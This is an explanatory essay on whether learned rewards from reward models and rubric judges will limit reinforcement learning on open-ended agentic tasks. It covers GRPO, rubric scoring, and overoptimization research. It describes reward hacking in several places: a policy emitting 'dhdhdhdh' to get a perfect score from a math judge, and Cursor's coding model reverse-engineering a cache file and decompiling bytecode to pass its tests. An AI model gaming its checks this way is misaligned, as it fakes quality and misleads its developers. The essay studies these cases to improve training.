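# Will learned rewards become the bottleneck as reinforcement learning moves to open-ended agentic tasks?

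## Learned rewards, open-ended tasks and what a bottleneck would mean

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text. It has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a short program can check whether an answer is right. Developers want the same improvement in research, writing and assignments that take days, but no such program exists for those tasks. The score has to come from another model's judgment, which is only roughly right. People in the field disagree about whether this inaccuracy will eventually limit progress, and they use several of the key terms loosely.

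### From a score to a changed model

Researchers call the model in training the policy. In a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader scores each one, and the algorithm compares every score with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score of this answer − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

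Training then adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four attempts at an algebra problem score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and that prompt provides no training signal. A cap limits how far one update can shift the policy's probabilities, and most versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

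Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. The good paragraphs in a forty-page report therefore get the same credit or blame as the bad ones.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of such training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each training step, the R1-Zero model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, this produced about 5.3 million answers, which were graded without anyone having to read them. The model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

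### Where the score comes from

DeepSeek could grade on that scale because it used a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is right. In Lambert's example, the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20. It puts its final answer in a box, a line of code extracts it, and the reward is 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the verifier runs the model's code against a set of tests.

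Lambert compares this with a request to explain opportunity cost. Someone or something has to judge whether the explanation is clear, accurate and complete, and traditionally that is a reward model trained on human preferences. People see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The model then learns to give each answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will pick. Usually, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is modeled as σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Such a model can score any answer on any topic, but it combines everything people liked into one number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, note that reward models tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting.

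The newer tool is a language model that judges answers using a rubric. The rubric is a weighted list of criteria, usually specific to the prompt, and the judge marks each one as met or unmet. One of Lambert's sample rubrics is for a museum curator's request for five obscure artifacts to exhibit. Some of its criteria are countable (exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period) and some are vague (engaging language that stimulates curiosity). Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. Judges can also give partial credit. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which concerns agents that write research reports, the judge scores one criterion at a time with a whole number from 0 to 4, and the training code divides that score by 4.

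Reward models and rubric judges both supply a learned reward, which is a training score based on a model's judgment instead of a fixed program. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists known biases of judges, including a preference for long answers and for the judge's own writing, as well as difficulty grading questions that the judge could not answer itself. This last weakness is probably the hardest to fix, because a developer training its strongest model cannot simply use a much stronger one to grade it.

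Developers have been wary of learned rewards, as DeepSeek was when training R1. It did not use them on reasoning problems because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs. For helpfulness, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, but used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage because it had found that using them for longer could lead the policy to exploit them. Over that stage, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. AlpacaEval's grader is also a language model, so the rise is weaker evidence of greater helpfulness than it appears.

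By the time of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek had stopped using reward models that output only a number. For hard-to-verify tasks, it now prepares training data with rubrics and uses the policy itself as the judge, training its judging and writing together. DeepSeek says this arrangement scores robustly with only a small set of human annotations. Other developers seem to be moving the same way. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though companies only partly document the practice.

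### Definite answers and cheap checks

Whether reinforcement learning can use a verifier instead of a judge depends on how easily a result can be checked, not on whether the task has a single right answer. Toner shows this in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory. A poem written to set constraints has no single right answer, but checking the constraints is easy. This check doesn't measure quality, since a poem can meet every constraint and still be bad. The Allen Institute for AI has trained models on instructions that are easy to check in this way, such as keeping to a certain length or avoiding certain words.

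An open-ended task is best defined as one whose result no available program can fully check. In a market analysis, a program can confirm last year's revenue figures and add up the columns, but most of the analysis has no definite answer or quick check. There is no answer key for which competitors the client should worry about, and nobody will know for years whether the forecast was any good. The real check on a research plan is to carry out the research. A week-long assignment, such as moving a company's accounts to new software, produces dozens of files and messages, and the client may not discover what went missing until the next quarter. Partial checks exist in all three cases, which is why the definition says "fully". An agentic task is one that a model does over many steps with tools such as files, code or a browser. Many agentic tasks have verifiers, and the difficulty arises when a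 task is both agentic and open-ended.

People could do the grading, and they do when there is little to grade. Toner objects that a policy then gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay people to read, and that harder tasks need graders who are harder to find. If an expert spent ten minutes on each answer in a run the size of R1-Zero's, the grading would take nearly 890,000 hours.

*What is RLVR?*, Kyars's preface to an online textbook on training with verifiers, argues that the more verifiable a task is, the more training can improve it, and calls writing "extremely unverifiable". Toner is less sure that the rule is so strict, because some skills that models learn on checkable problems, such as noticing a mistake and backtracking, are useful nearly everywhere. She guessed that automatic checks would cover only a small proportion of what people want from AI, but that enough skill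 would carry over for models to learn much of the rest from smaller, hand-curated sets of tasks.

### The rubric reward and its errors

Gunjal and colleagues define the basic rubric reward as the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is a criterion's weight, and each c is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. A verifier is the special case with a single criterion that a program checks. Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark from 1 to 10, which gave the best results overall. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) follows a convention that gives bad behavior negative weights. Its "verifiers" are language-model judges. It divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, so a perfect answer still scores 1 but a harmful one can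 fall below zero.

Suppose a rubric for a market analysis has three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and an expert and the judge both mark the same analysis.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the size of the market from named sources | 5 | met | met |
| Explains why customers would switch suppliers | 3 | met | not met |
| States what evidence would change the recommendation | 2 | not met | not met |
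| Score | | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The analysis has a fluent paragraph about switching, and the judge accepts it. The expert knows the trade and can see that the reasons given would not move any real customer. The judge's 0.8 is the proxy reward, the score that training raises. The expert's 0.5 is the gold score, the best available measure of real quality, which developers keep out of training. The proxy–gold gap is how far the proxy reward overstates the gold score, here 0.3. (Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define a "proxy gap" with the opposite sign, as the true objective minus the proxy.)

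The harm from a gap of 0.3 depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose the policy also wrote a plainer analysis, which sizes the market and states what would change the recommendation but leaves out switching. The judge and the expert both give it 0.7. The judge scores the fluent analysis higher, 0.8 to 0.7, even though the expert prefers the plain one, 0.7 to 0.5. GRPO uses only the judge's scores, so it trains the policy toward the worse analysis.

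A sloppier judge might credit every answer with explaining why customers switch, giving the plain analysis 1.0 and the fluent one 0.8. Both scores are 0.3 too high, but subtracting the group's average removes the error, so the policy moves in the right direction. An error that raises all scores equally therefore does no damage under GRPO, but the policy can learn to trigger errors that affect only certain answers. This is grader exploitation, in which the policy raises the proxy reward through the grader's errors instead of through better work.

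### Overoptimization

Early in a run, proxy reward and real quality tend to rise together. Wang and colleagues attribute the later divergence to strong optimization, which pushes the policy toward kinds of output that were rare in the grader's training data, where the grader's scores are least reliable. Overoptimization is training past the point where the gold score stops rising while the proxy reward still climbs. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy can earn a high proxy reward on new prompts too, but that reward no longer tracks real quality.

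In an early case that Lambert reproduces, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a preference dataset in half, built a reward model from each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the held-out one. Other researchers have mathematically related the loss of quality to how far training moves a policy from its starting point.

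The gold score in that experiment came from another reward model, which can only approximate an answer's quality. Plesner and colleagues explicitly distinguish their gold standard from an ideal grader, which nobody can build. Their gold standard is three strong commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5), while cheaper judges do the grading in training. Two people with expertise in rubrics reviewed 50 of Opus's marks and found no errors. That is somewhat reassuring, but 50 marks is a small sample, and if the commercial models make some of the same mistakes as the cheaper judges, the measured gap between them will understate the judges' error. Grading by human experts is the obvious check, but it is slow and expensive.

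### When the grader is the bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input whose improvement would now raise real quality most. A grader's error rate alone does not show whether the grader is the bottleneck. A grader can make many errors without being the bottleneck if the policy is still improving and more compute would help it further, while a fairly accurate grader can be the bottleneck if more compute, data and tasks have stopped helping. Two experiments could settle the question. The first keeps the grader fixed and trains for longer, to see whether the gold score still rises. The second trains with a better grader, to see whether the gold score rises by more than it would have if the same money had been spent on compute.

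Both experiments are necessary because a flat gold score might mean that the policy is exploiting the grader, but it might just as well mean that the model is too small or has learned what it can from its tasks. A better grader would not help in either of the last two cases.

Plesner and colleagues ran something close to the grader swap. They trained small open models from the Qwen3 family against a range of judges on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and had the three commercial models score the results. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.37 when the judge was GPT oss 20B, 0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and 0.46 with Grok 4.20, a much more expensive judge. At the prices they record, grading 96,000 answers would cost about $8 with GPT oss 20B, $43 with Gemma and $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6. Grading costs on the order of that last figure kept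 the gold-standard models out of training. Switching from GPT oss 20B to Gemma therefore gained eight points for about $35, which would buy very little extra training. Switching from Gemma to Grok gained one more point, too little to mean much. On these numbers, the grader was the bottleneck with GPT oss 20B and had more or less stopped being one with Gemma, at least as measured by three model judges. The comparison with compute is an inference, since the experiment varied the judges but not the length of the runs.

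The same experiment shows why, for the test, a "better grader" has to mean one that produces a better policy. GPT oss 20B agreed with the gold-standard models more closely than Grok did, but produced a weaker policy. On the harder HealthBench tasks, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 26B had about the same agreement score as judges, 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Training against Gemma gave one of the best policies in the study, while training against Qwen3 8B left policies below their starting point. Plesner and colleagues do not establish why. Part of the reason may be that the agreement score counts errors one criterion at a time, whereas GRPO depends on how the weighted totals rank answers to the same prompt.

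The result of such a test holds for one policy, one set of tasks and one length of training. The three main forecasts differ on how it will change as policies grow stronger and tasks become longer and more open-ended. The first is that policies will find graders' errors faster than developers can fix them, so grader exploitation will increasingly limit progress. The second is that graders will improve as fast as policies, because the advances that produce a stronger policy also produce a stronger judge. The third is that something else will limit progress, such as compute, the supply of realistic tasks, or how far skill learned on checkable problems transfers to other tasks.

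## The case that grader exploitation will bind harder

The pessimistic forecast assumes that developers will train harder against imperfect graders, on tasks where grading errors are more common and harder to spot. It does not assume that graders will get worse. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of the argument in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. When Patel asked why labs do not reward each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, Karpathy replied that labs do try this with language-model judges, but that such judges are "giant things with billions of parameters, and they're gameable". He thought training against one might work for 10 or 20 steps, "but you can't do 100 or 1,000".

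In his example, a policy solved mathematics problems and a judge marked the solutions. During the run, the reward suddenly jumped to its maximum. The solutions had begun to start normally and then turn into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was absent from the judge's training data and that the judge happened to mark as perfect. Many attempts and a reward for whatever worked were enough for the policy to find it.

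Karpathy had made a similar point in an August 2024 post, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. He wrote that training on human preferences cannot run for long before the model learns to game the reward model. He has since become more hopeful. In his *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), an edited transcript of a public conversation, he allows that people can make almost any task checkable to some extent, and that a council of language-model judges might give reasonable results even for writing. He also complains that coding agents write bloated, brittle code, and guesses that their training rewards elegance poorly or not at all.

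Wang and colleagues state the pessimistic view more firmly and offer a hypothesis for why "reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter". A grader compresses many qualities into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score. If the fabricated proof is easier to produce, strong optimization will find it. However, their paper is a survey that uses the hypothesis to organize other people's experiments, and it doesn't measure the trend.

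### Four premises

The forecast is at its strongest as four separate claims:

- Training runs will get longer.
- Graders are less accurate on work that is hard to check.
- Stronger policies find more of a grader's errors.
- Long outputs offer more places to make a mistake that the grader misses.

All four claims are empirical. The one about hard-to-check work is nearly true by definition, but experiments are still needed to measure how much accuracy graders lose on such work.

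Spending figures support the pessimists' expectation that reinforcement learning runs will get longer. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major recent capability gains to increased compute for reinforcement learning and say the labs are intent on increasing it further. According to the agency Digital Applied, the coding-tool company Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold for its Composer 1.5 model without changing the pretrained model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. The trend may slow because improving capability this way is expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* says that on tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, letting it think for longer often seems more efficient than training it more. But it also says that data on scaling reinforcement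 learning are limited, and that the training has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

But compute is only a rough guide to how strongly training optimizes a policy against any one grader. A developer can use ten times as much compute on new tasks, longer attempts or a larger model and hardly add to the pressure to exploit a particular judge's errors. More efficient training, by contrast, gets more optimization out of the same compute. The direct test is to keep a rubric and a judge fixed and extend the training run.

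For hard-to-check work, the usual test compares a judge's marks with those of a better judge across subjects. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used the majority vote of three frontier models as the better judge. GPT-4o-mini agreed with it on 82.9% of medical criteria but only 75.8% of scientific ones. The much stronger GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects, and a third judge, weaker than either, agreed more often in science than in medicine. A change of subject can therefore make a judge less reliable, but it does not always do so. Neither subject is as hard to grade as a business forecast or a week-long assignment, where the premise matters most. Evidence from such tasks will always be difficult to get, because whatever makes the work hard for the judge also makes the better judge's marks less trustworthy.

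Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 illustrates the claim about stronger policies. Some tasks required the model to rebuild a feature that was missing from a codebase, with tests as the reward. Cursor found that the model's workarounds became more sophisticated as it became more adept. In one case it found a leftover cache file and reverse-engineered the format to recover a deleted function signature. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools. The model was exploiting programmatic tests, not a judge. It was also becoming more capable and more heavily optimized at the same time, so we can't tell from this example which change made the workarounds more sophisticated.

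Experiments that vary only the size of the policy are cleaner, and so far they don't support the premise. Mahmoud and colleagues found that exploitation of a weak judge grew similarly for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Testimony from industry is also mixed. Barber and Denain collected the views of 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training tasks, and heard consistently that resistance to reward hacking is the most important quality of a task. They add that models have become better at avoiding reward hacking over the past year.

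Longer outputs give a judge more chances to miss a mistake. If each claim in a report has an independent 1% chance of containing a mistake that the judge will miss, a report with 10 claims has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such mistake, and a report with 200 claims has about an 87% chance. Even when the judge catches a mistake, it may have little effect on a single score for the whole output. Cursor describes attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in which one call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid calls barely changes the final reward.

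Length has a compensating effect, however, because a judge's random mistakes tend to cancel out over many criteria. The danger comes from mistakes that lean the same way every time. Training on open-ended prompts does seem to lengthen answers, but only slightly. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained against a reward model on chat prompts wrote answers averaging 729 tokens on AlpacaEval, compared with 668 for the untrained model and 400 for models trained on mathematics prompts. Correcting for style lowered the win rates by only two or three points and did not change the models' ranking. These results are weak support at best for the idea that policies hide errors in longer answers.

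### The 2022 overoptimization curves

Much of the quantitative case goes back to an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed to measure how far a developer can train against a reward model before real quality falls. Human labels were too expensive for all the measurements this required, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. It scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labeled as the better one. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for testing. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

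With this design they could measure the proxy–gold gap precisely, though it leaves out any mistakes people make when they judge answers.

To measure how far training had moved a policy, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence from the starting model. For each answer that the trained policy writes, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that policy is to write it than the starting model was. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero for an unchanged policy. Because it behaves like a squared distance, they defined the distance d as its square root. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

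gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting model scores 0. The constant α governs the early gains and β the eventual decline. The curve probably fails very near the start, where its slope would be infinite, but it fitted the rest of the runs well. The proxy reward kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell, and its growth eventually became about proportional to d. With larger reward models, α hardly changed and β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

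Gao and colleagues also tested a simpler optimization method, where the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the best. The curve for this method is d(α − βd). They chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve chosen after seeing all the data.

Gao and colleagues link the constants to different kinds of grader error. Suppose a grader's score were real quality plus random noise. Part of every gain in proxy reward would then be luck, or half of it if quality and noise varied equally. This would make training less productive, but the gold score would still rise whenever the proxy reward did. The gold score fell, so noise alone can't explain the result. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the policies drifting into kinds of answer unfamiliar to the reward model, of which Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh" is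 an extreme case.

One of their results counts against the pessimists' view. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its best gold score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and the proxy–gold gap was almost the same too. This agrees with the later finding for rubric judges. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warn that neither policy was powerful enough to manipulate a grader on purpose. If training teaches stronger policies to do that, the curves may no longer hold.

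### A race between optimization and the grader

If we use natural logarithms and set α = 1 as an invented example, the gold score peaks at d = e^(1/β − 1), where it equals β × d. The position and height of the peak therefore depend heavily on β.

| | β = 0.25 | β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | 20 | 55 |
| Gold score at the peak | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| Distance at which the gold score is back to 0 | 55 | 148 |

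Cutting β by a fifth moves the peak almost three times as far out and more than doubles its height. At a distance of 55, where a policy trained against the better grader peaks, one trained against the worse grader has lost everything it gained.

Whether longer training helps or hurts therefore depends on whether grader quality keeps up with optimization. Longer runs increase d. The other three premises imply that β will be higher on open-ended agentic work, because the grader is less accurate there, the policy is better at finding the grader's errors, and the outputs are longer. The forecast comes true if these pressures grow faster than developers can lower β.

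Under the formula, a modest reduction in β can offset a much longer training run. In the experiments, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps when there was no penalty on distance, so a run ten times as long moved the policy about ten times as far. To move the peak in the example from 20 to 200, β would have to fall from 0.25 to about 0.16, a cut of just over a third. But nobody has measured β for a modern judge on a week-long assignment, and it could easily be much higher there than on the short instructions Gao and colleagues used.

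### Stopping early, staying close and retraining

Developers can stop before the gold score falls, much as DeepSeek limited preference rewards to a short stretch of R1's training. But they then give up whatever the policy would have learned from a longer run with a better grader. In the example, a developer who stops at a distance of 20 keeps a gold score of 5.0 and misses the further 5.9 available with β = 0.20.

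Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy against a weak judge, and its HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. A policy trained against a stronger judge was still improving at the final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Stopping the weak-judge run at step 200 would have prevented the loss, but that policy would still have scored lower than the other. (Both runs also suggest that Karpathy's limit of 10 or 20 steps was far too low for rubric judges.) So early stopping does little to answer the pessimists. They can accept that no competent developer will release a model that writes "dhdhdhdh" and still expect progress to level off, which would be enough to make learned rewards a bottleneck.

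Developers also need a gold score to know when to stop training, because the weak judge's own scores kept rising until about the end of the run. Having better judges or experts check a few hundred answers occasionally takes much less work than having them do all the grading, but even that may be slow on tasks that take an expert days to assess.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty made it level off sooner without raising it at any given distance. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. More generally, distance is a crude measure of harm. A policy that learns a useful new way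 to structure research moves away from its starting model, and the penalty applies to that just as it applies to exploitation. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior a great deal while adding little distance.

Correcting for one known weakness does not reliably help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that learn from preference pairs without training a separate reward model. The same curve fitted their results, with GPT-4-judged win rates as the gold score. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between distance and win rate, but overoptimization continued and may have got worse.

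Retraining the grader is the most promising reply, because it tries to reduce the grader's errors instead of avoiding them. The developer trains for a while, collects fresh judgments of the policy's new answers, updates the grader and continues. Gao and colleagues calculate from their curve that splitting the total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by β × d × log k. In the example with β = 0.25, a single round to a distance of 55 ends with no gain, while two rounds covering the same total distance end at about 9.5, close to the peak of 10.9 that the better grader reached in one round.

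This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. It also leaves the effect of random noise untouched. Each round also requires fresh judgments. Gao and colleagues trained each reward model in their main comparison on 90,000 pairs, which would take 15,000 hours a round at ten minutes of expert time per pair. A modern judge starts with far more knowledge and should need fewer pairs. Still, time and money spent on relabeling can't go to more tasks or longer training, and a developer without the resources for another round has to stop there.

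Karpathy raised a different objection in his conversation with Patel. Developers can add "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the retrained judge will have its own weaknesses: "There's an infinity of adversarial examples." He thought repeating the process would probably make them harder and harder to find, though he wasn't sure. Wang and colleagues are less optimistic. They expect that a policy and a grader that adapt to each other will often settle on shared blind spots.

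Whether retraining the grader helps depends largely on whether the person supplying the new labels can see the mistake. Anyone can tell that "dhdhdhdh" is not mathematics, but a fluent, wrong explanation of why customers would switch suppliers is much harder to catch. If the labeler accepts it too, retraining teaches the grader to keep rewarding it.

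## The case that graders will keep pace with the models they train

Optimists point out that a judge is a language model too, so it improves for many of the same reasons as the policy. They accept that judges make mistakes, but expect those mistakes to become rarer or harder to exploit at least as fast as the pressure from training grows. In the earlier worked example of overoptimization, cutting β by about a third made up for a training run ten times as long. That target is demanding but not absurd, and optimists have several reasons to think developers can meet it.

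### Why checking can be easier than producing

The oldest of these reasons is that a model can often recognize good work that it could not reliably produce. Researchers call this the generation–verification gap, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) is an attempt to exploit it on tasks without a verifier. To write a market analysis, the policy has to choose sources, estimate the market's size and work out what would make customers switch. The judge starts from a finished text and can concentrate on one claim at a time. GRPO also needs only a comparison between attempts, not a perfect grade.

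The gap is especially wide in some kinds of software engineering (SWE). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* attributes AI's very high performance on such work to a simple procedure in which the model builds a set of tests, then spends a huge amount of time improving its program against them. This works best when the program can improve in small steps, good tests are fairly easy to write, and running them takes few resources, none of which is true of a plan for entering a new market.

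Checking also gets harder when the flaw is an omission. A judge can look up a revenue figure, but to detect that an analysis leaves out the most dangerous competitor, it needs information about that competitor. That information is much of what the writer needed. The optimists' best reply is that the judge doesn't need to be the stronger model if it is given something the policy did not have, such as a reference answer, a search tool or more time.

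### Buying accuracy with more verdicts

Giving the judge more time is the easiest of these advantages to arrange. A reward model that outputs only a number gives the same number each time it grades the same answer, so running it again is useless. A generative reward model writes out its judgment in text, which varies from run to run, and developers can pay for several judgments and combine them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, describe one with 27 billion parameters that they built at DeepSeek. It works as follows:

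1. The model reads the prompt and the competing answers, and writes down principles for judging them.
2. It writes a critique of each answer using those principles.
3. It gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.
4. It repeats all this up to 32 times, with the answers in a new order and freshly written principles. A program adds up each answer's scores.
5. In the most accurate version, a second model estimates which of the verdicts are sound, and the program counts only the better half.

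Suppose the judge compares the fluent and plain market analyses from the earlier example three times, scoring them 8–7, 6–8 and 7–8. The first verdict alone would favor the fluent analysis, but the plain one wins on total score, 23 to 21.

Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the judge, mostly on prompts that already had a label for the best answer. The judge received +1 for giving that answer the top score and −1 otherwise. Much of the method's appeal is that it makes judging checkable even when the work being judged is not, but the check is only as accurate as the labels.

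They measured how often the judge picked the best answer, averaged over four benchmark scores:

| Verdicts per question | All verdicts counted | Better half counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

On one benchmark, 32 combined verdicts from a 27-billion-parameter judge were about as accurate as a single verdict from a 671-billion-parameter one. This supports the claim that developers can improve grading by using more compute, but the returns diminished quickly. The first seven extra verdicts raised accuracy by 2.7 points, and the next 24 raised it by only 0.4.

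Voting has this limit because it only removes errors that vary from one verdict to the next. If a judge marks a criterion correctly 70% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, a majority of nine will be right about 90% of the time. But if a persuasive phrase lowers the judge's accuracy to 30%, a majority of nine will be right only about 10% of the time, so the extra verdicts make the result worse.

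The benchmarks also don't show whether these judges train better policies. Liu and colleagues left that to future work, and Plesner and colleagues later found that a judge's agreement score can be a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy is. On questions with checkable answers, an ordinary reward model that outputs only a score was more accurate than the generative judge built from the same base model, 66.7% to 63.2%, even when the judge used extra verdicts. Liu and colleagues suggest that generative judges need stronger reasoning to check such answers thoroughly.

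But stronger reasoning did not help in the one case tested. On a sample of 300 questions, DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length about mathematics and code, judged less accurately than a smaller model fine-tuned for grading. This was a small test of an early reasoning model, but it suggests that a new policy will not automatically be a better judge, and that developers may have to train specifically for judgment.

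Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that generative judges were too inefficient for large-scale use during training, but DeepSeek later used the policy itself as one to train DeepSeek-V4. At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded, one Gemma verdict on each of 96,000 answers would cost $43. Getting 32 verdicts on each would cost about $1,400, which is still far less than one verdict per answer from Claude Opus 4.6.

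### What a rubric contributes

A rubric gives the judge information as well as structure. One prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. With a rubric, the judge doesn't need that medical knowledge and only has to check whether the answer applies the formula, recommends about 150 and explains the partial dose.

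One test of whether rubrics help judges used about 3,000 medical prompts, each paired with an answer that practitioners had approved and a deliberately altered version of it. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. However, altered answers are easier to judge than those of a policy that has spent hundreds of training steps learning what the judge rewards.

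Gunjal and colleagues then used rubrics as rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 prompts in medicine and another 20,000 in science. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The main baseline used the same judge without a rubric and asked it for a score from 1 to 10. The best rubric method beat that baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so the improvement on GPQA-Diamond is only a few percentage points. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse than writing a rubric for each one.

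In a smaller experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. It helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Prompt and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
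| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added almost eight points, and turning the reference into a rubric added about four more. Much of the benefit therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer contains. This supports the pessimists' case for tasks at the limit of what anyone knows, since someone still has to supply the reference.

But the third row supports the optimists, because writing criteria raised the score by eight points even without a reference answer. In a related test, rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter model, the same size as the policy, did almost as well, at 31.9%. A model can apparently help to grade work at its own level by first deciding what to look for. The quality of the criteria matters, though. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write its own grading principles, its accuracy as a judge barely changed. It rose by a point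 or two when they used the known right answers to keep only principles that had led to correct verdicts.

The HealthBench gains are also less certain because GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test. Mahmoud and colleagues found that this judge disagreed with a panel of frontier models on about one medical criterion in six. Some of the improvement may therefore come from exploiting the grader, which the same judge would not detect. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which largely avoids this problem because it has an answer key.

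Gunjal and colleagues also found that removing all the criteria that described mistakes to avoid left the score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that useful criteria of this kind are hard to generate because the writer has to foresee how the model will go wrong. Writing a rubric to block exploits is hard for the same reason, since the policy may not have found the exploits yet when the rubric is written.

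### Judged rewards in production

Despite these doubts, several developers now use judged rewards to train models they release. The Chinese company Moonshot says its Kimi K2 model acts as its own critic on tasks without a verifier, such as research reports. According to the blog summary *Kimi K2*, the company first taught the model to judge using a mixture of public and in-house preference data. The model then compares its answers in pairs against internal rubrics, according to the technical notes *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). Throughout the run, Moonshot keeps updating the critic using the policy's latest attempts at verifiable tasks.

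This is the clearest attempt to design a grader that keeps pace with the policy. Each time the policy changes, the critic trains on the new policy's outputs, and verifiers supply the correct verdicts without human labor. It works for open-ended tasks only if judgment learned on mathematics and code carries over to research reports, much as Toner hoped other skills would.

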